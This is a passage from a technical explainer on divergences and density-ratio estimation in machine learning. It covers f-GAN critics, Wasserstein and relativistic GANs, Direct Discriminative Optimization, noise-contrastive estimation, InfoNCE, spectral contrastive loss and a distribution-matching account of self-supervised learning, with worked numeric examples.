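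Tsuchida and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy*, extend MMD to a wider family of divergences. When the kernel is bump-shaped, the squared MMD is a squared distance between smoothed versions of p and q. They replace this squared distance with other Bregman divergences. One example, generated by the function 2 log cosh r, lies between 0.42 and 1 times the squared MMD if the kernel never exceeds 1. If the smoothed data distribution is the first argument of the divergence, the data still enter the training objective through a plain average. The model's part is no longer quadratic, so estimates from a fixed number of model samples are generally biased, but drawing more samples can reduce the bias. Tsuchida and Nielsen prove that these divergences, like MMD, are robust to contaminated data. They suggest using them for generative models but have not yet trained one.

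A developer can also train a network to choose the features on which the kernel compares pictures. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that the gradients are unbiased when this network is fixed. When the network learns from samples which features best separate real pictures from generated ones, the gradients are biased relative to those of the ideal network.

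## Can a trained classifier supply the missing density ratio?

Yes, a developer can train a classifier to tell real data from the model's own samples, turn its output into an estimate of p(x)/q(x), and use that estimate to reduce any f-divergence. The limits on estimating divergences from samples still apply, as errors in the classifier.

### A bound built from tangent lines

The method rests on the tangent-line bound from *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, by XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan. Take a convex function f and a slope v. Of all the straight lines with slope v, the highest one that never rises above f is u·v − f*(v), where

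f*(v) = the largest value of u·v − f(u) over all u.

Mathematicians call f* the convex conjugate of f. Since the line stays below f, f(u) ≥ u·v − f*(v) for every u and v.

Now choose any function T(x), called the critic. At each outcome, set u to the density ratio t(x) and v to T(x), and average over the model's distribution:

D_f(p‖q) = E_q[f(t)] ≥ E_q[t·T − f*(T)] = E_p[T(x)] − E_q[f*(T(x))].

The last step uses q·t = p, which removes the ratio. The bound holds for every critic T and is exact when T(x) = f′(t(x)), because the line then touches f at t(x). A developer can therefore search for the best critic by adjusting T to raise the bound, using only samples.

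| Divergence | f*(v) | Best critic | A (t = 2) | B (t = 1.6) | C (t = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | exp(v − 1) | 1 + log t | 1.69 | 1.47 | −0.61 |
| Reverse KL | −1 − log(−v), for v < 0 | −1/t | −0.50 | −0.63 | −5 |
| χ²(p‖q) | v + v²/4, for v ≥ −2 | 2(t − 1) | 2 | 1.2 | −1.6 |
| χ²(q‖p) | 2 − 2√(1 − v), for v < 1 | 1 − 1/t² | 0.75 | 0.61 | −24 |
| Squared Hellinger, H² | v/(1 − v), for v < 1 | 1 − 1/√t | 0.29 | 0.21 | −1.24 |
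| Total variation, TV | v, for v from −½ to ½ | ½ if t > 1, −½ if t < 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For forward KL, the critic in the table averages 1.374 over the data, and exp(T − 1) averages 1 over the model's samples. The difference, 0.374, is the true value of the divergence. Several conjugates are defined only for some inputs, so Nowozin and colleagues end the critic network with a function that keeps its output in the allowed range. For reverse KL, this function is −exp(−v), where v is the network's raw output.

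### Why a classifier learns the ratio

Suppose we mix 100 real examples with 100 generated ones. In the three-outcome example, the mixture contains on average 75 As, of which 50 are real and 25 generated. The best possible classifier gives each A a 2/3 probability of being real. The odds are 2 to 1, which is the density ratio at A. The odds for B are 40 to 25, or 1.6, and the odds for C are 10 to 50, or 0.2.

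Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan derive the general formula for the density ratio from Bayes' theorem. If D(x) is the probability that x is real, the ratio of real to generated density is D(x)/(1 − D(x)), multiplied by the number of generated examples per real one. They note that researchers used the same method for case-control studies in 1998 and for particle physics in 2008, before GANs existed.

The usual loss for such a classifier is −log D(x) on a real example and −log(1 − D(x)) on a generated one. This is maximum likelihood for a binary label, so the classifier itself learns by minimising forward KL. In the example, the best classifier's average loss on real data plus its average loss on generated data is 1.181, compared with 1.386 for a classifier that always answers ½. The gap of 0.205 is twice the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, an f-divergence that averages the KL from p and the KL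 from q to their equal mixture.

Converting D to t magnifies errors when the classifier is nearly certain. An output of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999 and an output of 0.9999 gives 9,999, although their losses hardly differ.

### Training a generator against a critic

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN in 2014, with a classifier as the critic. Two years later, Nowozin and colleagues extended the idea to every f-divergence. Their method, f-GAN, repeats five steps:

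1. Draw a batch of real examples.
2. Draw equally many random inputs and run the generator on them.
3. Estimate the bound by averaging T over the real examples and subtracting the average of f*(T) over the generated ones.
4. Change the critic's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the estimate.
5. Change the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The gradient runs from the critic's output back through each generated example to the generator's parameters.

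Goodfellow's version allowed several critic updates for each generator update, so that the bound would be tight before the generator changed. Nowozin and colleagues compute both updates from a single pass. They prove that this converges when started near a solution, if the objective curves upwards in the generator's parameters and downwards in the critic's.

With the best critic, f*(f′(t)) equals t·f′(t) − f(t), so the generator follows the exact gradient of the f-divergence, Σ ∇θ q(x)·[f(t) − t·f′(t)]. *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN* (Shen, Chen and Zhang, 2022) uses an equivalent form of this gradient, in which each generated example moves in the direction where log t rises fastest. The divergence affects only the size of the step, which is proportional to t for forward KL, constant for reverse KL and proportional to √t for squared Hellinger.

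One estimate of log t is therefore enough for all of them, so f-GAN doesn't need to train a different critic for each divergence. Shen and colleagues train the critic as an ordinary classifier whichever divergence they minimise. They prove that for several common divergences this gives less noisy results than f-GAN on large samples when the model can't match the data exactly. When it can, minimising any of the f-divergences they study gives equally accurate results in the limit of large samples, provided the critics come from the same family.

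Critics can work well on easy problems. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, using a small network as the critic. For the five divergences they tried, the final bound was 1% to 10% below the lowest divergence any single bell curve could achieve, which they calculated exactly.

### When the critic is too weak

Suppose the critic in the three-outcome example can tell A from the rest but gives B and C the same output. The best bound it can reach is the forward KL between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.75), the distributions that remain after we merge B and C:

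0.5·log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.75) = 0.144.

The true forward KL is 0.374. Training the generator against this critic can also make the model worse. Any model that gives A a probability of 0.5 brings the bound to zero, including (0.5, 0.05, 0.45). The true forward KL of that model is 0.681, almost twice that of the original model.

This problem comes from minimising a lower bound. A VAE minimises an upper bound on forward KL (up to the entropy of the data), so a low value guarantees a low divergence. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) extends the VAE approach to every f-divergence. The method pairs each x with a hidden variable z. The divergence between the distributions of pairs is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions of x alone, so it is an upper bound. Both networks minimise this bound, so they do not compete.

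This kind of bound on reverse KL needs a density for the data, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to both the data and the model's outputs. The density of the noisy training set is a kernel density estimate, and they can compute its gradient from a few nearby points. But training then fits the model to a smoothed copy of the data.

### Choosing from a list of models

For total variation, a weak critic can be good enough if the developer is only choosing from a finite list of models. Henry Scheffé's 1947 test compares two candidates, q₁ and q₂. S is the set of outcomes that are more likely under q₁ than under q₂. The developer computes the probability of S under each candidate, measures the fraction of the data that falls in S, and picks the candidate whose probability is closer to that fraction.

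For q₁ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and q₂ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), S contains only C, the one outcome likelier under q₁. C has probability 0.5 under q₁ and 0.333 under q₂. Its frequency in the ten-point sample of four As, three Bs and three Cs is 0.3, which is closer to 0.333, so the test picks q₂. This is the correct choice because the TV from the true distribution is 0.233 for q₂ and 0.40 for q₁.

In 1985 Yannis Yatracos extended the test to n candidates. The extended test uses one set for each pair of candidates, and the developer picks the candidate whose largest mismatch with the data, over all these sets, is smallest. Each set acts as a TV critic that outputs ½ inside the set and −½ outside. *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) explains that the largest mismatch between two candidates over these sets is exactly their TV.

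They can miss differences between a candidate and the data, but the resulting error is bounded. Let OPT be the TV distance from the data to the best candidate. Ignoring sampling error, the best candidate differs from the data by at most OPT on every set, so the chosen one does too. The two candidates are then within 2·OPT of each other, so the chosen one is within 3·OPT of the data.

A small example nearly reaches this limit. With four outcomes, let the data distribution be (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and the candidates be (0.4, 0.201, 0.199, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The set S contains the first two outcomes. Its probability is 0.5 under the data, 0.601 under the first candidate and 0.4 under the second. The second candidate's value is slightly closer to the data's, so the test picks the second, even though its TV from the data is 0.3 and the first candidate's is 0.101.

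According to Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2025), in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?*, a number of data points proportional to log(n/δ)/ε² is enough to choose among n candidates so that the chosen one's TV is at most 3·OPT + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. By a standard inequality, with ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, about 84,000 data points are enough for a thousand candidates and about 153,000 for a million.

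These numbers are possible because the developer never measures any candidate's TV from the data, which *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness* (2021) notes would take many more samples. As a result, nobody can check the answer. Running the procedure several times and picking the best result means selecting from a list again, which worsens the guarantee from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9.

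The factor of 3 is the best possible for a method that must return one of the candidates. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) showed that a method that may return a distribution outside the candidates can achieve a factor of 2. Aamand and colleagues point out that the known algorithms for achieving 2 take longer as the number of outcomes grows, so they never finish on continuous data. Aamand and colleagues also repaired an error in the earlier proof about the factor of 3, and proved that a mixture of the n candidates can do no better than 3 − 2/n.

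Choosing by TV tolerates small flaws that make forward KL infinite. A candidate that is perfect except for giving probability zero to one data point in a thousand has a TV of 0.001. But a bound of 3 times the best candidate's TV is useless unless that TV is below one third, because TV can't exceed 1. Language models rarely get that close on long documents, because small errors at each token add up until one can tell which distribution almost any text came from.

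A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so its candidates form an infinite family. The method can handle some infinite families if the sets are simple enough. *Density estimation for Hellinger via minimum-distance estimators* (2026) extends it to Hellinger distance for families such as mixtures of bell curves, but large networks are far more complicated.

### Errors from limited samples

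Even a critic from a rich enough family has to learn from a finite number of samples. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that if a developer trains a critic on some samples and evaluates it on fresh ones, the estimated divergence is too low on average, unless training always finds the best critic. This is because fresh samples give an unbiased estimate of the trained critic's true value, which can't exceed the best critic's.

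Their example uses the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with the data centred at 1 and the model at 0. The true distance is 1, and T(x) = x is a best critic. Suppose the developer trains the critic on one real and one generated sample. About 76% of the time the real sample is larger, and training produces T(x) = x, which gives an average estimate of 1 on fresh samples. The other 24% of the time, training produces T(x) = −x, which gives an average estimate of −1. The overall average is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52.

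Larger batches for the generator's updates don't remove this bias, because it comes from the critic's training. Evaluating the critic on its own training samples can cause the opposite error. With one real A and one generated C, an unrestricted critic can make the estimated forward KL arbitrarily large.

Large KL divergences are also hard to confirm from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that take N samples from q and return a lower bound on KL(p‖q) that is correct with high probability for every p and q. They proved that such a bound almost never exceeds log N, even if the method also has a complete formula for p.

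No method can reliably show, from N samples of q, that the forward KL from p to q exceeds log N. A mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the forward KL from p to the mixture is at most log N. But at least a quarter of the time, N draws from the mixture all come from q. A method that often returned more than log N on samples from q would therefore also do so too often on samples from the mixture, where it would be wrong.

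With a million samples, the largest KL that can be certified is 13.8. If a language model's forward KL is 0.1 per token, its forward KL for a thousand-token text is 100, which would take about 10⁴³ samples to certify. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for a method that has only samples from both distributions.

McAllester and Stratos were responding to MINE, a 2018 method that trains a critic to measure mutual information, the KL between the joint distribution of two quantities X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The MINE paper said a moderate number of samples was enough, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality. They suggest using maximum likelihood to train one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's.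 The difference is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, but it can reach large values, and in their experiments it did better than the critic-based bounds.

### When real and generated samples never overlap

Suppose the data are always 0 and the model always produces θ. For every θ other than 0, the JS divergence is log 2, TV is 1, H² is 2 and both KLs are infinite. Moving θ from 10 to 0.1 changes none of them, so there is no gradient to follow. An early GAN has a similar problem. Its outputs lie on a thin surface that contains almost no photographs, so a good classifier can separate real from generated images almost perfectly.

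In a GAN that minimises the JS divergence, the loss pushes a generated image x by D(x) times the gradient of log t. If the classifier gives the image a probability of 0.001 of being real, the push is only a thousandth of that gradient, so the worst images change the least. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by having the generator minimise −log D(x), which changes the factor to 1 − D(x), or 0.999 here. Nowozin and colleagues showed that this change keeps the same solution, and they used it for other divergences too. But the generator no longer follows the gradient of the divergence.

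In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues limited how steep the critic could be. If T's values at any two points can't differ by more than the distance between those points, the largest possible value of E_p[T] − E_q[T] is the Wasserstein distance. In the example this distance is |θ|, which has a useful gradient whenever θ ≠ 0. Their Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit crudely, by clipping the network's weights. Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope, which made training more stable.

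*(f,Γ)-Divergences* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2021) puts the same slope limit on the critics of f-divergences. The result is no longer an f-divergence, but it is still zero only when p = q, whereas the weak critic above couldn't tell B from C at all. In the example, the limited version of forward KL also gives |θ| instead of infinity. In tests on image generation, raising the learning rate eventually made Wasserstein GANs collapse but made little difference to the new method.

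### GANs and discriminators since 2025

Diffusion and autoregressive models have since taken over most image generation, partly because GANs had a reputation for unstable training and for mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that a better loss fixes both problems.

An ordinary critic can separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then lower its loss by moving every image just across the boundary, perhaps all to the same place. Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, introduced in 2018, which depends on the difference between the critic's outputs for a generated image and a real one. This effectively puts a boundary around each real image. They also penalise the critic's squared slope on both real and generated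 images, and prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

On a data set with 1,000 equally common combinations of digits, a generator trained with an ordinary GAN loss and both penalties produced 693 of the combinations, and one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. With the penalty on real images alone, training diverged under either loss, even though the relativistic version has the same convergence proof in that case. The proof only covers behaviour near the solution, and such proofs are evidently a poor guide to the start of training.

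Their full model, R3GAN, reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 on 256-pixel faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN they set out to simplify. On 64-pixel ImageNet images it reached 2.09 with one network run per image, while the diffusion model EDM reached 2.23 with 79 runs. R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

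*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (DDO; Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does without the separate critic, but it needs a model that can compute q(x), at least approximately. The developer freezes a copy, r, of the trained model, generates samples from it, and uses the ratio q(x)/r(x) as the odds that x is real. Training q to distinguish real data from r's samples brings q/r towards p/r, and therefore q towards p.

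DDO doesn't train two networks against each other, and the samples come from r, which stays fixed during a round of training. The data enter the loss through a plain average, so for a fixed r the loss is a proper scoring rule, and it minimises a Bregman divergence rather than an f-divergence. When training starts, q equals r and the average gradient is half that of maximum likelihood. The two methods differ more as q moves away from r, because DDO gives more weight to outcomes whose probability training has already lowered.

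In practice, log q(x) can be in the thousands for an image, which makes the classifier's output get stuck at 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the log-ratio by a constant β. If β is below 1, the best model overcorrects and doesn't match the data distribution. With β = ½, the best model is proportional to p²/r, which is (0.602, 0.386, 0.012) in the three-outcome example. The outcome that the model had produced too often appears about eight times less often than it should.

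The image scores improved a great deal:

| Data set | Before DDO | After DDO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 |

These are Fréchet inception distances for diffusion models. Each round of DDO took less than 1% as many passes through the data as the original training. Zheng and colleagues tuned β for the best scores, so the gains don't show that the models' distributions moved closer to p. For the loss without β, they prove that both forward and reverse KL shrink as the loss approaches its minimum, if the ratios between the data, the copy and the model stay within fixed limits.

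DDO also suits text because it differentiates log q(x) and does not need to pass a gradient through a sampled token. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, to help them produce text in fewer steps.

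## What does contrastive training estimate?

Contrastive training estimates a density ratio from two sets of samples. GAN training uses such a ratio to improve the generator. Contrastive training often has no generator, and the useful product is the ratio itself or the features a network learns to compute it.

Suppose we crop two pieces, x and y, from photographs. Matched pairs come from the same photograph and have the distribution p(x, y). Random pairs come from two different photographs and have the distribution p(x)·p(y). The ratio is

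t(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)).

For example, suppose every crop shows either grass or sky, each half the time. In matched pairs, both crops show grass 40% of the time, both show sky 40% of the time, and they differ 20% of the time. In random pairs, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. The ratio t is therefore 1.6 for crops that agree and 0.4 for crops that differ. The average of log t over matched pairs is 0.193. This is the mutual information between the crops, which is the forward KL from matched to random pairs.

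Let p be the distribution of matched pairs of real crops and q the distribution of random pairs. Nobody has a formula for either, but samples of both are plentiful. A batch of 512 photographs gives 512 matched pairs and 512 × 511 = 261,632 random ones. Neither distribution changes during training, which makes the problem easier than training a generator.

### Learning a density by comparison with noise

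An older contrastive method does produce a density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, wanted to fit models whose normalising constant nobody can compute. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a noise distribution n(x) with a known density, such as a bell curve.
2. Draw ν noise samples for each data point.
3. Let the model output log q(x) = s(x) + c, where s is a network and c is one extra number that sets the overall scale. Convert this to a probability that x is real, D(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + ν·n(x)).
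4. Adjust s and c to lower the average of −log D(x) over the data plus ν times the average of −log(1 − D(x)) over the noise.

The model itself acts as the classifier, so there is no separate critic. It learns the ratio p/n, which gives p because n is known. DDO, the image-model method that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, is noise-contrastive estimation with that copy as the noise.

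Maximum likelihood can't learn c, because raising c always lowers the log loss. In contrastive training, raising c also makes the classifier mistake more noise for data, which adds to the loss. In the three-outcome example, take uniform noise with ν = 1 and a model whose proportions are already correct. The loss is 1.300 at the correct scale, 1.408 if we double every output and 1.409 if we halve them. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012) proves that with enough data the method finds the right shape and constant, provided the model family contains the true distribution and the noise covers every region where data occur.

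As ν grows, the method turns into maximum likelihood. Its gradient is

−E_p[(1 − D)·∇log q] + ν·E_n[D·∇log q].

With many noise samples per data point, D is close to 0, so the average over the data becomes the maximum likelihood gradient. The product ν·D approaches q/n, so the average over the noise becomes the gradient of Σ q(x), the model's total. For a normalised model, the total is always 1 and its gradient is zero. For an unnormalised model, this gradient keeps the outputs correctly scaled, because doubling every output of a correctly scaled model lowers the log loss by 0.693 but raises the total by 1.

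If the noise has the same distribution as the data and the model is normalised, the variance of the estimated parameters is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, where ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. That is twice as high for ν = 1 and 1.1 times as high for ν = 10. When data are abundant and computing is scarce, using many noise samples is inefficient. With a fixed total of data and noise samples, the variance is proportional to (1 + ν)²/ν, which is lowest at ν = 1. Even then, it is four times the variance of maximum likelihood with the same total number of samples, all of them data. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) studies this setting. According to its follow-up, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), noise with the same distribution as the data is good enough, though not optimal, and even the best noise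 doesn't match maximum likelihood.

Contrastive training works worse when the noise looks nothing like the data. A classifier can tell photographs from random static just by checking whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so the model would learn little else.

The same method saves computation when a model must choose among many labels, because the loss needs scores for only a few of them. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that these estimates also approach the accuracy of maximum likelihood as the number of wrong labels in each comparison grows.

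### InfoNCE and its ceiling

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, wanted useful features and no density. They argued that predicting every detail of an image wastes a network's capacity, since an image can hold thousands of bits and a label with 1,024 categories only 10. Their loss, InfoNCE, turns training into a multiple-choice question. Given y, the network sees K candidates for x, of which one is the true match and the other K − 1 are random draws. It gives each candidate a positive score g(x, y), and the loss is

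−log [g(x₁, y) / Σⱼ g(xⱼ, y)],

where x₁ is the true match.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that candidate i is the match is proportional to p(xᵢ|y) times the product of p(xⱼ) over the other candidates. Dividing by the product of p(xⱼ) over all candidates leaves p(xᵢ|y)/p(xᵢ), which is the ratio t(xᵢ, y). The loss is therefore lowest when g equals t. Multiplying t by any factor that depends only on y gives the same loss, because that factor cancels.

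van den Oord and colleagues also showed that log K minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. Since the loss can't be negative, the bound never exceeds log K, which is 6.93 nats, or 10 bits, for 1,024 candidates. With the two kinds of crop and K = 2, the best possible loss is 0.597, and the bound is 0.096, half the true value. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) considers it likely that natural images share more information than log K.

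InfoNCE still underestimates mutual information when there are more candidates than the ceiling requires. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) proved that with the best critic InfoNCE measures a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the KL divergence is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. By the same formula, a mutual information of 10 bits gives an estimate of at most 9.0 bits with 1,024 candidates.

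Their remedy adds one more possible answer, "none of these", and sometimes draws every candidate at random so that this answer is correct. Multiplying all the scores by a constant now changes the probability of "none of these", so the scale of the ratio is no longer arbitrary. The developer can then average log g over matched pairs to estimate the mutual information. Among the losses that Ryu and colleagues tried, this one gave the most accurate estimates, but it didn't improve the learned features.

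InfoNCE remains popular despite its ceiling, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that researchers largely credit its popularity to its low variance. InfoNCE also learns useful features. van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on 100 hours of speech to pick out the true continuation of a recording. A linear classifier on the network's features identified the speech sound 64.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for standard hand-designed audio features and 74.6% for a network trained on the labels.

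In that experiment, accuracy was 64.6% when the wrong answers came from other recordings of the same speaker, but 57.3% when they came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. In the mixed case, the network can often pick the right answer from the voice alone, so it probably had less need to learn what the speaker was saying.

### Fitting the ratio by least squares

Regression offers another way to learn the ratio. Suppose we could minimise the average squared error E_q[(g − t)²]. Expanding the square gives

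E_q[g²] − 2·E_q[g·t] + E_q[t²].

Since q·t = p, the middle average is E_p[g], which needs only samples from p. The last average is 1 + χ²(p‖q), which doesn't depend on g, so we can drop it and minimise

E_q[g²] − 2·E_p[g].

The minimum is at g = p/q, and its value is −(1 + χ²(p‖q)). In the three-outcome example, the ratios are 2, 1.6 and 0.2, and both averages are 1.66, so the minimum is 1.66 − 3.32 = −1.66. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere scores −1, and the shortfall of 0.66 is the chi-squared divergence. (Apart from its sign and a constant, this is the tangent-line bound for chi-squared.)

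So we can easily minimise a squared error in the ratio, although we can't minimise χ²(p‖q) itself with a plain average over the data. When we fit g, both distributions stay fixed, so the unknown E_q[t²] is a constant that we can ignore, just as we ignore the entropy of the data in maximum likelihood. When we train a generator q, E_q[t²] is what we want to reduce. The fitted critic can estimate it, but we have to refit the critic whenever q changes, as in a GAN.

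Large ratios make the fit noisy. Suppose a collection has a million photographs, each with its own unique caption. The ratio is a million for a correct pair and zero for any other, so E_q[g²] for the best critic is also a million. Only correct pairs contribute to this average, and only one random pair in a million is correct. A sample of 10,000 random pairs has a 99% chance of containing no correct pairs, in which case the estimate is zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 100 million. Getting within about 10% of the true value would take about 100 million random pairs. InfoNCE avoids this problem because its estimate would stay near its ceiling.

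### The spectral contrastive loss

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, train a network f that turns a crop into a list of k numbers, its features. The loss is

−2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are a matched pair, x and x⁻ are a random pair, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If we write g(x, y) = f(x)·f(y), this is exactly the least-squares objective. The loss therefore fits the density ratio with a dot product of features.

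In the grass and sky example, the best single feature is 1 for every crop. It fits the average ratio and gives a loss of −1, but it doesn't distinguish grass from sky. With two features, the best choice is (1, 0.775) for grass and (1, −0.775) for sky. The dot product is then 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for two crops of the same kind and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for two of different kinds. These values fit the ratio exactly, so the loss reaches its minimum, which is −1.36 because χ² is 0.36. The second feature separates grass from sky without any labels.

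Real images have far more patterns than the network has features, so the network keeps the patterns that explain most of the ratio. In matrix terms, it finds the top eigenvectors of a table of ratios, weighted by how common each crop is. HaoChen and colleagues treat this table as a graph that links two crops if one photograph could produce both. Crops of two very different French bulldogs may not be linked directly, but a chain of crops of intermediate bulldogs can connect them, whereas links between dogs and cats are very rare. If links between classes are rare enough, and the graph doesn't split into more clusters than the features can represent, a linear classifier on the features provably makes few mistakes. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best features.

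The loss can also be estimated without bias from any batch of two or more photographs, which helps when large batches are impractical. To control large ratios, HaoChen and colleagues scale every feature list to the same length, so that the dot product can't exceed a chosen limit μ. On Tiny-ImageNet, a data set of small pictures, accuracy after 800 passes through the data was 40.8% with a limit of 1, 49.9% with a limit of 3 and 47.8% with a limit of 10. The limit can evidently be far below the true ratio of some pairs without doing harm, though 1 is too low on this data set.

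After the same number of passes, the spectral loss scored 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, while SimCLR, a popular method with an InfoNCE-type loss, scored 90.6% and 48.1%. These margins are slight, and each spectral figure is the best result from the three limits. On full ImageNet, after 100 passes, the spectral loss scored 67.0% and SimCLR 66.5%.

### Which divergence gives the best features?

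Any f-divergence can be used to build a contrastive loss. *f-MICL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the tangent-line bound on the divergence between matched and random pairs and trains the network to raise it, whereas a GAN lowers the divergence between data and model. The features can't make matched pairs easier to tell from random ones than the raw images do, so a higher divergence means the features have kept more of the difference. *f-MICL* replaces the true density ratio with a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two feature vectors. For chi-squared, using a dot product instead of that function gives the spectral loss.

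They compared the losses by training a linear classifier on the features and, for text, by correlating the similarity of two sentences' features with the similarity of the sentences themselves (correlations are shown here times 100). VLC is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, Σ(p − q)²/(p + q).

| Data set | SimCLR | KL | Jensen–Shannon | χ²(p‖q) | VLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
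| STL-10 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30.6 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 43.5 | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia text | 77.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 55.1 |

Squared Hellinger scored 89.5 on CIFAR-10, in the middle of the pack. On full ImageNet, Jensen–Shannon reached 76.5%, chi-squared 74.6% and KL 73.9%.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the best divergence depends on the data set, and they recommend choosing it on held-out data. However, the evidence for large differences between divergences is weak. Apart from VLC's low score on text, the biggest gaps are on Tiny-ImageNet, where SimCLR scored 30.6%. HaoChen and colleagues got 48.1% from SimCLR on the same data set, also with a ResNet-50 network and 800 passes. That is higher than any score in that row of the table, so details of the training set-up apparently matter more than the divergence. Ryu and colleagues also found that several losses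 gave features of similar quality.

Reverse KL and χ²(q‖p) failed outright, with the network generally giving every image the same features. Under reverse KL with the bell-shaped function, the penalty for separating a matched pair grows exponentially with the squared distance between its features. The reward for separating a random pair grows only in proportion to the squared distance, so the penalty usually dominates. The form of the critic also matters. VLC with a plain cosine similarity scored 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes, the same as guessing.

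### Self-supervised learning as distribution matching

If a more accurate estimate of mutual information doesn't improve the features, maximising mutual information is a poor explanation of why contrastive learning works. The explanation also has a theoretical problem, because scrambling the features reversibly leaves their mutual information unchanged but can make them useless to a simple classifier.

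Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, propose a different account. The encoder turns each matched pair (x, y) into a pair of features (z, z′), whose distribution we can call R. The developer chooses a distribution P for such pairs, for instance one in which z can be anywhere and z′ lies close to z. Training then minimises

KL(R‖P) = −E_R[log P(z, z′)] − H(R).

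The average of log P pulls matched features together, and the entropy H(R) spreads features out so that different images don't collapse to one point. This is a reverse KL because R is the distribution that training changes. It is feasible because the developer wrote down P and can compute it anywhere, so only the entropy of R needs estimating. Estimating it with kernels leads to SimCLR, and using the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian leads to VICReg, which uses no random pairs. Both methods also contain a mutual-information term.

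Mikulasch and Zenke trained six kinds of model with and without that term and found no systematic difference on any of their data sets. On ImageNet-100, for example, the VICReg-like model scored 74.7% with the term and 75.9% without it, while the SimCLR-like model scored 73.1% with it and 72.1% without. How they estimated the entropy mattered more. On CIFAR-100, for features on a plane and without the term, the bell-curve formula gave 69.5% and kernels gave 65.3%.

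They argue that spreading the features out already encourages the encoder to keep different images apart, and that an encoder that loses no information already has the maximum mutual information. This goes against the common view that self-supervised learning works by discarding irrelevant detail. Mikulasch and Zenke point out that feature lists often have hundreds or thousands of entries, while researchers estimate that natural images vary along only a few tens of dimensions. On this account, the benefit comes from how the features are arranged. Ryu and colleagues similarly argue that contrastive learning works because it forces the density ratio into a structured form, such as a dot product of two feature lists.

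Mikulasch and Zenke also prove that matching the right distribution can recover the hidden variables behind the data, up to stretching, rotating and shifting. The proof covers models that predict the next features from earlier ones, and it assumes normally distributed prediction errors, an encoder that loses no information and predictions that cover the whole feature space. In a test on synthetic, swirl-distorted videos of a moving dot, a linear function of the learned features explained 94% of the variation in the dot's true position.

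## When can reverse KL be minimised, and what does a teacher model add?

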